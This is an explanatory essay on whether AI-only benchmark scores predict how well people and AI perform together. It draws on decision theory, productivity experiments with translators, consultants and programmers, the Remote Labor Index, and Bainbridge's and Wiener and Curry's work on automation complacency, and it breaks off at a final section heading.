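# Do gains on AI-only benchmarks predict how well people and AI perform together?

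## What AI-only benchmarks measure and what a human-AI team is judged by

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Developers use benchmarks to compare AI systems, and in most benchmarks the system works alone. In practice, many of these systems work with a person. A radiologist reads a scan with a program's assessment on the screen, a programmer reviews code that a model wrote, and a driver supervises a car that steers itself. Computer scientists study such pairs, and psychologists have spent decades studying how pilots and plant operators work with automatic equipment. Both groups have reason to ask whether people get better results when a developer replaces the AI system they use with a higher-scoring one.

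### Three scores for one task

Answering this question requires three scores for the same task on the same scale, such as the share of correct answers. The *machine-alone score* (M) is how well an AI system does the task alone. The *human-alone score* (H) is how well people do it without the system. The *team score* (T) is how well a person and the system do it together.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review of 106 experiments, uses these scores to define two standards. *Augmentation* means the team does better than the person alone (T > H). *Synergy* means the team does better than both the person alone and the machine alone (T > max(H, M)). On average, the teams in the review achieved augmentation but not synergy.

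Whether to look for augmentation or synergy depends on the alternatives. If the law requires a doctor to make the diagnosis, the AI can't work alone, so augmentation is what matters. If the AI could work unsupervised, a team without synergy is a worse choice than its better member, at least on whatever the experiment measured. But Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a person who prevents a few very serious errors may be worth including even if average accuracy falls.

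Few publications report all three scores, so a reader trying to connect research on benchmarks with research on human-AI teams often lacks one of them. Benchmarks report the AI's score alone (M). Studies of people working with generative AI, when they measure performance at all, tend to report the scores of people alone (H) and of the team (T), but not M.

### One machine score, two outcomes

Two tasks from the review show how little M can reveal by itself.

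| Task | Machine alone | People alone | Team | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | Augmentation without synergy |
| Naming birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% | Augmentation and synergy |

On the hotel review task, people gained 14 points with the AI's help, but they would have gained 18 by copying all of its answers. On the bird task, the team scored 9 points higher than people alone and 17 points higher than the AI alone.

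The machine scores match because *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) used prepared answers in place of a real AI system. Workers recruited online each labelled 30 items. The prepared answers were right on 19 of 20 ordinary items, 2 of 5 items from one difficult group and 1 of 5 from another, for a total of 22 of 30 (73%). The difficult groups were very short reviews and reviews with many exclamation marks in the review task, and pairs of similar wrens and similar woodpeckers in the bird task. Some participants worked unaided. Some saw the system's answers and were told it was 90% accurate. Others saw the answers and, on the ten difficult items, a note on how often the system failed with items of that kind.

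On both tasks, only the people with the notes did significantly better overall than unaided people. The confidence intervals for their gains centre on 14 points for the reviews and 8 for the birds, so the team scores in the table very probably come from the people with notes. On one pair of woodpeckers, the machine's answers without the notes made people do worse than unaided people. In a third task, classifying satellite images, unaided people already scored about 90%, and the machine, with the same 73% accuracy, made no significant difference to their overall accuracy with or without notes.

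Participants could also have done much better on the hotel reviews. A review is either truthful or deceptive, so a participant who read that the system was right on only 20% of a given kind of review could have reversed its answer and been right on 80%. Reversing the answers in both difficult groups and copying the rest would have given 26 correct answers out of 30, or 87%. But accuracy on the difficult reviews did not significantly improve. Synergy was possible on this task, but participants did not use the information well enough to achieve it.

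These experiments are small, with about 25 people for each task and condition, so the contrast is more reliable than the exact percentages. M also depends on the choice of cases. The same machine would have scored 95% on a benchmark of only the ordinary items.

### Three meanings of "predict"

Someone who asks whether M predicts T may want to know the team's *level*, meaning what the team will score given the machine's score. The hotel and bird results are evidence against any simple answer, since the machine scored 73% in both cases but the team scored 69% on the hotel task and 90% on the bird task.

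A hospital choosing between two programs needs only the ranking of the programs by M to match their ranking by how much they help its doctors. A manager who reads that a new model scores twenty points higher may also want to know how much improvement to expect in the office. The hotel and bird figures can't show whether M predicts either one, because each task had only one machine. To test this, an experimenter has to give comparable people the same task with at least two systems.

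The *carry-over rate* is the change in team score divided by the change in machine-alone score when one AI system replaces another. In an invented example, office clerks sort letters by department and get 75 of every 100 right without help. Machine A gets 70 right on its own. Clerks who see its suggestions wrongly overrule 7 of the 70 correct ones and fix 15 of the 30 wrong ones, so the team gets 63 + 15 = 78 right. The office then switches to machine B, which gets 80 right on its own. If the clerks accept correct suggestions and fix wrong ones at the same rates as before, the team gets 72 + 10 = 82 right. The machine-alone score has risen by 10 points and the team score by 4, so the carry-over rate is 0.4.

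In general, let *a* be the share of the machine's correct answers that people leave correct, and *c* the share of its mistakes that they put right. Then

T = aM + c(1 − M),

and as long as *a* and *c* stay the same, the carry-over rate is simply a − c, here 0.9 − 0.5. A low rate can therefore be good news: clerks who repair nearly every mistake leave a better machine little to add. Clerks who copy everything have a rate of exactly 1 and contribute nothing. The rate describes what a benchmark gain is worth to a team, and it would be a poor grade for the teamwork.

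A steady rate also doesn't guarantee synergy. If the office uses machine C, which gets 90 letters right, and keeps the same habits, the team gets 86 right. The team has improved again, but for the first time it does worse than its machine alone.

All this assumes that the clerks keep the same habits when the machine changes. Suppose instead that C is so seldom wrong that they check it less carefully and catch only one mistake in ten. The team score is then 81 + 1 = 82, the same as with B, and the carry-over rate for this last step is zero. If the clerks became even more careless, the rate would turn negative, and the team would do worse with C than with B despite C's higher benchmark score. A benchmark measures M, while most of the disagreement about benchmark gains is about how *a* and *c* change.

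### A benchmark built from real jobs

The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, is among the current AI-only benchmarks closest to ordinary work. Its 240 projects include product models, floor plans, animated advertisements and data analysis, and most are past jobs that the researchers bought from freelancers. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent, a system that works through a task in many steps with software tools, receives the client's brief and files and hands in a finished product. Human evaluators compare it with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

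In October 2025 the best agent reached 2.5%. In November 2026 the best score was 41.3%, for the model described in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which lists 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The rise since 2025 is not due to the models alone, so even M measures a model together with its equipment. In July 2026, when the best score was 15.8%, Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* described a much more generous set-up than the original, with up to 24 hours per project, professional design software and a second AI agent that reviewed each draft as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision.

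People supply the past work in this index and judge the new work, but nobody works with the agent while it does a project. Mazeika and colleagues instructed the agents "Do not ask any questions", and they left out jobs that depend on contact with the client, such as tutoring, or on a team, such as project management. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the public leaderboard, also lists customer service as excluded. These choices are sensible for a test of automation, since a project has to be self-contained for different agents to attempt it on equal terms, but they also exclude much of the work in which a person and a machine would have to deal with each other.

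The scoring is also all-or-nothing. A floor plan that a freelancer could fix in twenty minutes fails, just as a corrupt file does. For each project, one of the index's economic measures takes the lower of the human's price and the machine's cost, and it treats the machine's cost as infinite if its product fails. The measure therefore assigns each job entirely to a person or entirely to a machine. It does not include the case where a freelancer starts from the agent's draft, or the time someone must spend checking whether the draft is any good.

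Checking the AI's work may take considerable time. In one project, GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but its 3D model was malformed. A client had to open the 3D file to discover this. Mazeika and colleagues reported that their evaluators needed only about 11 minutes per product because early failures were obvious, and they expected checking to take longer as the products improved. If so, as the automation rate rises, a supervisor has fewer bad products to catch, but each takes more work to identify.

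This gap is separate from a more familiar complaint about benchmarks. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) observe in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks often favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train their systems specifically to score well on them, so scores overstate what the systems can do in a real job. Better benchmarks can fix that problem, but even a perfect benchmark of AI working alone would not measure what a person does with it.

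### Three ways of working together

Teams also differ in how they divide the work, and M bears on each arrangement differently.

In most experiments, the machine advises and the person decides each case. Vaccaro and colleagues found this arrangement in more than 95% of the systems they reviewed, including those in the hotel and bird tasks. The person can err through *over-reliance* (following the machine when it is wrong) or *under-reliance* (ignoring it when it is right). In the letter-sorting office, over-reliance lowers *c* and under-reliance lowers *a*.

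An airline pilot with the autopilot engaged has a different role. The machine acts, and the pilot does the *monitoring*, which means watching an automated system to catch and correct its failures. Doing nothing counts as approving what the machine does. M mostly reflects the long stretches when all goes well, whereas the pilot contributes mainly in the few moments when something fails, and must then notice in time and still know what to do.

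In other tasks, the person and the machine must exchange information to succeed. A client who knows what the ring should look like but cannot model it has to describe it to a designer who can. Researchers have built games that require this kind of exchange, such as GuessWhich, in which a person questions a machine about an image shown only to the machine. H and M can barely be measured for such tasks because neither side can finish alone, and almost any success would count as synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues excluded these tasks from their review because they lacked those scores. To score the machine automatically, a developer must replace the person, usually with another program. The AI critic in the later runs of the Remote Labor Index replaces the client in this way, but it has no information beyond the brief.

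Work on these arrangements has produced four positions on the main question. The most straightforward is that gains carry over, because a machine that is right more often gives better advice and leaves fewer mistakes to catch. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that better automation can make people worse at their part of the work, since operators who seldom step in lose practice but must still handle the problems the machine can't. Others hold that team performance depends on how human and machine errors overlap, so a less accurate machine that fails where people succeed may be a better partner than a more accurate one that makes the same mistakes they do. Experience with visual dialogue agents, programs that answer questions about images, suggests that measured gains depend on the partner used in the test, since an agent can improve when paired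 with another program without becoming more useful to a person.

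## The case that better machines make better teams

The claim that benchmark gains carry over to teams of people and AI rests on logic as well as experiments. A person can ignore advice and decide as they would have without it, so advice should never hurt someone who uses it sensibly, and better advice should help more.

### The freedom to ignore advice

Decision theorists proved a version of this long before language models existed. The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that a rational person always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds the same idea in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and an unpublished note by the philosopher Frank Ramsey. "Rational" here means only that the person holds probabilities, revises them correctly as evidence comes in, and takes the action with the best expected result. Someone with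 evidence can choose a different action for each thing it might show. They can also take the same action whatever it shows, just as if they had ignored it, so their best policy can't be worse than ignoring the evidence.

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, apply this to AI advice. They write v(H) for the reduction in expected error that a person can achieve with their own information, and v(A, H) for the reduction when they can also use the AI's output. The AI then adds

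v(A | H) = v(A, H) − v(H),

which is never negative. The same reasoning puts a floor under the team score. A person who always ignores the machine scores H, and one who always copies it scores M. A rational person does at least as well as either, so T ≥ max(H, M). Once the machine is better than the person, the floor rises point for point with the benchmark.

A rising floor on team performance doesn't show that each new machine improves the team, because the old team may have been well above the floor. Showing that requires the new machine to be better in a strict sense defined by the statistician David Blackwell, which means that someone could reproduce the old machine's output by adding noise to the new machine's. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the more informative source then allows better decisions whatever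 the decision-maker's objective. Higher accuracy is a weaker property, because a new model can be right more often and still lack something useful that the old one provided. Those who stress the fit between person and machine begin their case with this possibility.

Amin and colleagues give a reason to expect that this seldom matters. They assume the person and the AI draw on a common pool of clues, and show that a better AI always adds more for a rational user if the share of the AI's clues that the person already has stays fixed. They argue that this share stays roughly fixed from one model generation to the next, because a model that picks up more clues at random from the same sources gets new and redundant ones in constant proportion. New sensors or new kinds of data would change the share.

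Even then, the team gains less than the machine. In an example with invented numbers in their model, the person and the AI each have an average squared error of 0.200 alone, and the person already has a quarter of the AI's clues. Together they reach 0.135. If the AI doubles its clues, its own error falls by 0.089 to 0.111, while the team's falls by 0.037 to 0.099. That is a carry-over rate of about 0.4 with a perfectly rational user.

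### What the argument takes for granted

The proof is sound, but it rests on assumptions about people that have to be tested. Amin and colleagues explain that to use advice rationally, people must know how reliable the AI is, how reliable they are themselves, and when each is more likely to be right. They acknowledge that people know far less than this, so they subtract a penalty for misuse from the value of the advice. If the penalty exceeds that value, the person does worse with the AI than without it.

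In Qi's (2026) model in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, team performance can rise with the scale of the AI as long as people judge its abilities accurately. Performance rises much more slowly if they underrate the AI, and a larger AI can make the team worse if they overrate it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes measuring how far real people fall short by comparing them with a rational decision-maker who faces the same task. The comparison distinguishes losses caused by following the AI too often or too rarely from losses caused by failing to tell good advice from bad.

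Checking must also take little effort. Suppose that half of a firm's invoices are fraudulent and that a clerk can find out for certain about any invoice by making a phone call. Because calls take effort, the clerk makes one only if it raises the chance of being right by more than 20 percentage points. Without an AI, a call adds 50 points, so the clerk calls about every invoice and gets them all right. With an AI that is right 70% of the time, a call still adds 30 points, so the clerk keeps calling. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, a call adds only 10 points, so the clerk stops calling and the team's score drops from 100% to 90%. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the score rises to 95%. Each choice is rational for the clerk, who saves effort, but the firm bears the cost of the errors.

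In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) work out when this can happen. In their model, the person can do any amount of checking, at a cost that depends on how much uncertainty it removes. If there are only two possible states of the world, advice never lowers the quality of the final decision. (This result doesn't apply to the invoice example, because a phone call has a single fixed cost.) Advice can lower it when there are three states, as when a patient may be at low risk, severely ill, or unsuited to the treatment, and the advice leaves the doctor confident enough to skip a valuable test. They prove that wherever such harm is possible, advice can be made steadily more informative in a way that first makes decisions worse and then improves them, as happened with the clerk.

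Finally, the proof covers a single decision by a person whose knowledge is fixed. If people lose knowledge after years of relying on good advice, the freedom to ignore the machine becomes less valuable, because they know less when they decide alone. And when a person's job is to monitor the machine, ignoring it isn't a safe default, because inaction counts as approval.

### Experiments with stronger and weaker models

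Experiments that vary the machine can show whether real users come close enough to these premises. Ali Merali, an economist at Yale, has run two. For *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), Merali recruited 300 professional translators and randomly assigned each to one of thirteen language models or to no model. The models differed in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train them. Training compute is a rough stand-in for M because models with more of it tend to score higher. Each translator worked from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic, translating one text unaided and then five more with the assigned model, if any, at about ten minutes a text. Three experienced translators graded the results out of seven, and high grades earned a bonus.

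For every tenfold increase in compute, the translators took 12.3% less time, their grades rose by 0.25 points (0.18 standard deviations), and their earnings per minute rose by 16.1%. The time saving falls to about 9% in Merali's alternative regression, which uses the logarithm of time. Translators who had been slow on the unaided text gained the most, 21.1% per tenfold increase, compared with 4.9% for the fast ones. The models' compute varied by only a little more than a hundredfold.

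Merali's second paper, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), extended the design to more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. They did jobs such as evaluating vendor contracts, either with no model or with one ranging from Llama-2 to GPT-5. Its best-known result is that each year of model progress cuts the time for a task by 8%. But that calculation includes the people who had no model and treats them as if they had one from November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, so it mixes the benefit of having any model with the benefit of having a better one. Among people who had a model, a tenfold increase in compute was associated with about 6% less time, but the data are consistent with anything from about 16% less time to 6% more.

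For the analysis and writing tasks, Merali also collected answers the models produced alone and had experts grade them the same way. This is one of the few experiments with all three scores, and its result raises a problem for the view that better machines make better teams.

| Change per tenfold increase in compute | Translators | Consultants, analysts and managers |
|---|---|---|
| Time with a model | 12.3% less | about 6% less (could be zero) |
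| Grade with a model, out of 7 | +0.25 | −0.03 (could be zero) |
| Grade of the model alone, out of 7 | not measured | +0.51 |

Unaided people averaged 3.5 on these tasks, and people with a model averaged about 4.3 whether the model was weak or strong. The strongest models averaged more than 6 alone. A submission needed a 5 to earn a $15 bonus, so participants with the best models would probably have made more money by submitting the model's answer unchanged. They would have been very unlikely to fall below the floor of max(H, M) if they had known how good their model was and acted on that knowledge.

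Readers who commented on *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts*, Merali's own summary, objected that the averages for individual models scatter widely and that the flat slope may depend on two outliers. The objection is reasonable, since the slope for assisted work comes from 167 submissions and the slope for the models alone from 109 answers. If the reported standard errors are right, the two slopes differ by about two and a half standard errors, so the models' gains are unlikely to carry over fully to assisted work, but half of the gains might. More data may exist, since Merali's 2025 registration of the study also lists solicitors and software engineers, whom the paper does not cover.

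A study of programmers compared models by benchmark score instead of compute. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 participants, most of them computer science students, 35 minutes to complete as many coding tasks as they could. Some worked without a model, and the others had one of seven models, either in a chat window or as autocomplete that suggested the next lines of code. The researchers chose models whose scores differed clearly on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems that a model solves alone.

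People without a model took 400 seconds per task on average. Those with CodeLlama-7b, the weakest model, took 10 seconds longer, while those with the larger CodeLlama-34b took 64 seconds less and those with GPT-3.5 took 78 seconds less. Of these three differences, only the one for GPT-3.5 was statistically significant. People with GPT-4o, the strongest model, took 60 seconds less, but Mozannar and colleagues added that group later, without random assignment. Except for GPT-4o, the team results broadly follow the models' order on the benchmark.

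Gains in benchmark scores were not proportional to gains in users' speed. Among the chat versions, CodeLlama-34b scored 19% higher than CodeLlama-7b on HumanEval, and its users were 22.8% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but its users were only 8.3% faster, with a confidence interval from 11% slower to 25% faster. No model significantly increased the number of tasks people finished. With a model, participants were 26% faster at manipulating data but 11% slower on algorithmic problems, even though Mozannar and colleagues took that category from HumanEval. One possible reason is that a benchmark gives the model the whole problem, whereas in the study the models received the task description only if the programmer typed it in.

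The two lines of research support a modest version of the optimistic claim. A much stronger model usually makes people faster, and none of these experiments shows a stronger model making a team clearly worse. But a buyer can't use the benchmark to predict how much a team will improve, and the results on quality for translators and consultants conflict.

### Handing over the work

Both researchers studied people who did the work themselves with a chatbot or autocomplete at hand. Current agents can take over whole tasks, and this allows a different argument for carry-over. Suppose a person hands over a share *d* of the cases, chosen without regard to difficulty, and the team scores T′ on the rest. Then

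T = dM + (1 − d)T′.

If the person hands over nine cases in ten, a 10-point gain in M raises T by 9 points even if performance on the remaining tenth doesn't improve. As *d* approaches 1, the person matters less, the team score approaches the machine's, and the carry-over rate approaches 1. This argument assumes much less about the user than one that relies on rational use of advice.

Chess went through this process over about two decades. In 1998 Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played the first match in which each player could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, according to History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event*. Later "freestyle" tournaments allowed any combination of people and chess programs, including people who just played the moves a program recommended. In 2005 two players using several computers won one of these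 tournaments against opponents with higher chess ratings and, according to KMWorld's *From computer to centaur*, better hardware and software. Kasparov concluded that human strategy combined with a computer's tactical precision was "overwhelming".

The advantage did not last, but it is hard to say when it ended. In February 2010 the mathematician Timothy Chow noted in *AI in Chess/Kasparov* that Kasparov's example predated the rise of the program Rybka and that the human contribution "keeps shrinking". In November 2013 the economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *What are humans still good for?*, cited a discussion among computer chess enthusiasts suggesting that the person might already add nothing, "although only recently". Yet History of Information names Intagrand, a team of people and programs, as the best freestyle player of 2014, so the turning point probably came no earlier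 than 2013. Top programs draw most of their games against each other, which makes any small human contribution hard to detect.

The human share shrank because the programs improved, and none of this suggests that stronger programs weakened the teams. But freestyle players nearly met the premises of the argument from choice. They knew their programs well, could check a doubtful move by having the computer analyse it further, and learned after each game whether they had won.

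A machine may be able to decide which steps of a task to leave to a person. In *Who Takes the Lead?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had four language models play a maze game with a human partner. On each turn the model either moved its own piece or passed the move to the person, and the team won when either piece reached the target. Three of the models could solve almost every maze alone. When the person had a shorter route, these three passed them the first move about 80% of the time, and otherwise they nearly always moved first themselves. The fourth model, which solved only 22% of mazes alone, made no such distinction. Four of the researchers played all the human parts, so the result is a demonstration more than a measurement. The person's only advantage was also a shorter route. The models could see the whole maze, and they always recommended a direction when they passed the first move.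 Real work is harder to divide because the machine has to recognise when the person has knowledge it lacks.

When people delegate to a machine and leave its correct answers alone, the team can't score below the machine. Suppose a machine gets 90 cases in 100 right and its supervisor catches 7 of the 10 errors, for a team score of 97. A new machine that gets 98 right improves the team even if the supervisor catches no errors. But if the new machine gets 95 right and the supervisor relaxes and catches only one error in ten, the team score drops to 95.5. An upgrade is therefore guaranteed to improve the team if the new machine alone beats the old team, provided people don't interfere with its correct answers. Merali's consultants appear to have interfered, since their work was worse than the best models' own answers.

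### Short tasks and rare failures

The main objection to this evidence is that the experiments did not measure some important effects of working with AI. Translators worked for ten minutes per text, consultants for about 26 minutes per task and programmers for 35 minutes in total. These sessions were too short to show whether people lose skills or grow complacent after months without a failure. Mozannar and colleagues list loss of skill, misplaced reliance and insecure code among the things they did not measure. Field trials last longer, but experiments that compare many models have so far been short.

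Speed and average grades are also almost no help in measuring rare failures. Merali's translators produced about 107 assisted texts per model. If a model made a disastrous error in one text in a thousand, a sample that size would have about a one-in-ten chance of including even one. If one did occur and the translator missed it, a grade of zero instead of five would lower the model's average by less than 0.05 points. An aviation regulator or a hospital could not use such data to decide whether a better machine makes its staff safer.

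A defender of the optimistic position can answer that better machines make rare failures even rarer. Suppose a machine fails in 100 of 10,000 cases and people catch 90 of the failures, so 10 get through. If the next machine fails in only 10 cases, people can stop checking and still let through no more than before. This works for any improvement large enough to outweigh the loss of vigilance, as long as the failures that get through are no more serious than before. If they are more serious, the team can be more dangerous even though the count is still 10.

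## Bainbridge's ironies: the case that better automation can weaken the human part

The argument that better machines make better teams depends on people still being able to do the work themselves and stepping in when the machine fails. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation can take that ability away. She wrote mainly about industrial plants that run continuous processes, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. The paper reports no experiment and draws on existing findings by psychologists and engineers about operators. By an irony she meant a combination of circumstances that produces the opposite of what one would expect. Her central example is that the more advanced a control system is, the more important its human operator may be.

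### What the designer leaves to the operator

A designer who sees operators as unreliable and inefficient will try to remove them. Bainbridge pointed out that designers make errors too, and that these can be a major source of trouble once the plant is running. She gave no figures, because the people who had collected them were reluctant to publish. The designer also can't automate everything, so the operator is left with the tasks the designer couldn't specify for a machine. These may be an arbitrary set, chosen without regard to human abilities.

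Two jobs usually remain. The operator monitors the automatic system and, if it fails, takes over or calls someone more experienced.

Taking over from an automatic controller requires manual skill. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while beginners overshoot and make it oscillate around the target. This skill depends on a feel for how much to adjust and when, which people lose without practice. An expert who has spent years watching the controller may therefore perform like a beginner when it fails, having to make a change and wait to see its effect. If the result looks odd, it is hard to tell whether the plant is faulty or the adjustment was misjudged, and correcting the adjustment adds to the work.

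Operators also need to understand the plant well enough to invent a response to a situation nobody planned for. Bainbridge argued that they acquire this kind of knowledge only by acting and seeing the results, and people retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. Trainees who are taught it in a classroom without practical exercises will probably understand and remember little. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

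Even a skilled operator has to know what the plant is doing right now. People who control a process by hand keep predictions and partly made decisions in mind. These are more useful than a list of readings but take time to build up, and some operators arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do so. An operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time and must act on very little information. Operators take over from the machine when something is already wrong, so they need to be more skilled and less busy than usual, but they are likely to be less skilled and busier.

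### Watching and judging

Bainbridge cited laboratory research on vigilance which found that even highly motivated people can't effectively monitor for more than about half an hour a display on which little happens. An alarm can do the monitoring, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks, and people stop checking equipment that has worked well for a long time. A traditional way to force attention was to make operators keep a log of the readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

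Asking an operator to monitor a computer's decisions also poses a logical difficulty. The owner installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, using more information and more exact criteria in less time. The operator can't check decisions as fast as the computer makes them, and can only judge whether they look acceptable. But if human judgement was too weak to make a decision, it is unclear why it should be good enough to approve one. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", which is too strong for some work. Checking a crossword solution is easier than finding it, and a nurse may know something about a patient that nobody entered in the database.

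The job is also dull but responsible, and it gives operators no chance to acquire the skills that the responsibility requires. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual control.

### Remedies and their price

Some of Bainbridge's remedies add more automation. Alarms should cover any rare event that someone must notice quickly, and the alarms may need alarms of their own, though she warned that too many flashing lights confuse people. If stopping the process is cheap and simple, the machine should stop it. If a failure becomes dangerous within seconds, the response must be automatic and reliable. If engineers can't provide such a response and a failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the plant. For slower failures, operators can practice on a realistic simulator until they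 respond without thinking. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has imagined, so operators also need training in general problem-solving strategies.

Other remedies protect the person's abilities without making the machine better. Operators could run the process by hand for a short time in each shift. If a person has to monitor the computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a pace that the person can follow, even when another method is technically more efficient. Automatic systems should also fail obviously, because a controller that compensates for a growing fault keeps the readings normal and hides the fault from the operator until it can no longer compensate. A developer who wants a high machine-alone score has no reason to adopt any of these measures, and slowing a computer to a human pace could lower the score.

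Operators get practice during normal work when a plant often needs their attention. The most successful automated systems rarely need anyone to intervene, so Bainbridge concluded that they may require the greatest investment in operator training.

Computer aid can also add more work than it saves. Bainbridge described a study by A. R. Ephrath in which the whole system performed worse with computer aid than without it, because the operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. This is the closest her paper comes to direct evidence that a machine can lower the team score, but the evidence is weak, since she cited a talk at a 1980 symposium and gave no numbers. She also cited a study by Ephrath and Young (1981), in which people performed better by hand when they had a single thing to control, but better with an autopilot in a busier cockpit simulator.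 She took this to suggest that aid works best when the workload is high.

### The errors nobody catches

A machine-alone score averages over all cases, while Bainbridge's operators matter mainly in the few that the machine gets wrong. Let *e* be the machine's error rate, which is 1 − M, and let *c* again be the share of its mistakes that people put right. If people leave its correct answers alone, the share of errors that get through is

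u = e(1 − c).

Suppose a machine is wrong in 10% of cases and its supervisor catches 80% of the errors, so 2% of cases end in an uncaught error. A new machine is wrong in 5% of cases, but the supervisor now catches only 50% of the errors, so 2.5% of cases end in an uncaught error. The benchmark score has risen from 90 to 95, while the team score has dropped from 98 to 97.5, a carry-over rate of −0.1.

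Most of that fall in the catch rate could happen without any change in the supervisor. Suppose half of the old machine's errors were obvious and the supervisor caught them all, while the other half were subtle and the supervisor caught 60% of them, for an overall catch rate of 80%. If the new machine makes only the subtle errors, an equally careful supervisor catches 60% of them, and the team's final error rate is still 2%. The team gains nothing because the new machine avoids only the errors the supervisor was already catching. If the supervisor then becomes slightly less careful and catches only half of the subtle errors, the team does worse than before. Bainbridge's remark that automation takes away the easy parts of a job and makes the hard parts harder covers both the change in the machine's errors and the drop in the supervisor's care, but only the second is a loss of human ability.

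A new machine with error rate e′ and catch rate c′ improves the team if

e′/e < (1 − c)/(1 − c′).

For fewer errors to get through, the machine's error rate must shrink by a larger factor than the share of missed errors grows. The table applies this to the supervisor who caught 80% of errors when the machine's error rate was 10%.

| New machine's error rate | Cut in machine errors | Catch rate needed to keep uncaught errors at 2% |
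|---|---|---|
| 8% | 1.25-fold | 75% |
| 5% | 2-fold | 60% |
| 4% | 2.5-fold | 50% |
| 3% | 3.3-fold | 33% |
| 2% | 5-fold | 0% |

The argument no longer holds once the machine's errors fall more than fivefold, as in the last row, because the team then improves even if people stop checking. The necessary cut is 1/(1 − c), so it grows with the share of errors people used to catch. A team that caught 99% of them needs a machine that makes a hundredth as many errors before it can stop checking without doing worse. Bainbridge's worry therefore applies most to modest improvements in systems that people supervise well, such as airliners and power stations, and least where people caught few errors to begin with.

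The formula leaves out several things that matter in practice, starting with false alarms. A reviewer might object to 80% of a machine's wrong answers and, mistakenly, to 5% of its right ones. If the machine is wrong in 10% of 1,000 cases, the reviewer makes 80 justified objections and 45 mistaken ones. If it is wrong in 5%, the reviewer makes 40 justified objections and about 48 mistaken ones. Most of the objections are now mistaken, although the reviewer is as careful as before. A reviewer who notices this has a good reason to object less often, and will then miss more real errors.

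The formula also counts serious and trivial errors alike, and it assumes that noticing a failure is enough to stop it, which isn't true in a plant or an aircraft. If *r* is the share of noticed failures that the person then handles successfully, the rate of harmful failures is e(1 − cr). With a 10% failure rate, if people notice 80% of failures and handle 90% of those, harm follows in 2.8% of cases. Alarms can replace attention, but they don't maintain the skill of taking over. If the failure rate halves and alarms keep the noticing at 80%, but operators get so out of practice that they handle only half of the failures they notice, harm follows in 3% of cases.

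### Warnings from the cockpit

Three years before Bainbridge's paper, Wiener and Curry (1980), in *Flight-Deck Automation*, questioned the belief that designers could automate human error out of aircraft. They suspected that cockpit automation might already have gone too far. In one of their examples, a twin-engine aircraft took off from Los Angeles in 1979 with a device that detects a loss of engine power on take-off and automatically turns that engine's propeller edge-on to the air. The device is meant to keep the crew from shutting down the wrong engine. A broken hose triggered it on a healthy engine. The crew then shut down the other engine, the only one still providing thrust, and the plane came down in the Pacific with loss of life.

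Wiener and Curry knew of no accident report that blamed a loss of flying skill, but instructors had told them of noticeable losses among pilots who relied heavily on automatic equipment. At one airline, as little as eight or nine months on a highly automated aircraft seemed to make good copilots passive, so the training manager had doubled part of the training for those moving to an older aircraft as captains. Many pilots chose to switch off the autopilot regularly to stay in practice.

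Wiener and Curry also suggested that the danger may not grow steadily with reliability. Operators of very unreliable equipment expect failures and become good at handling them, and very reliable equipment seldom needs operators to step in. Equipment of intermediate reliability could be "quite insidious", because it seems highly reliable and then fails when the operator isn't ready. If so, uncaught failures could first rise and then fall as a machine improves, and its benchmark score alone would not show which side of the peak it is on. They presented their suggestion as plausible and as a question for research, and experiments on complacency have since tested it.

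They did not oppose automation in general. Their best example of success is the ground proximity warning system, which alerts pilots who are about to fly into terrain. Congress made it compulsory in 1974, and such accidents then fell dramatically, even though pilots complained about its false alarms. With this system, the pilot flies and the machine monitors, which reverses the usual roles. The pilot stays in practice and aware of what the plane is doing, so most of Bainbridge's ironies don't arise. A better warning system can therefore help the team without weakening the person's part in it.

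### Misuse, disuse and the automation conundrum

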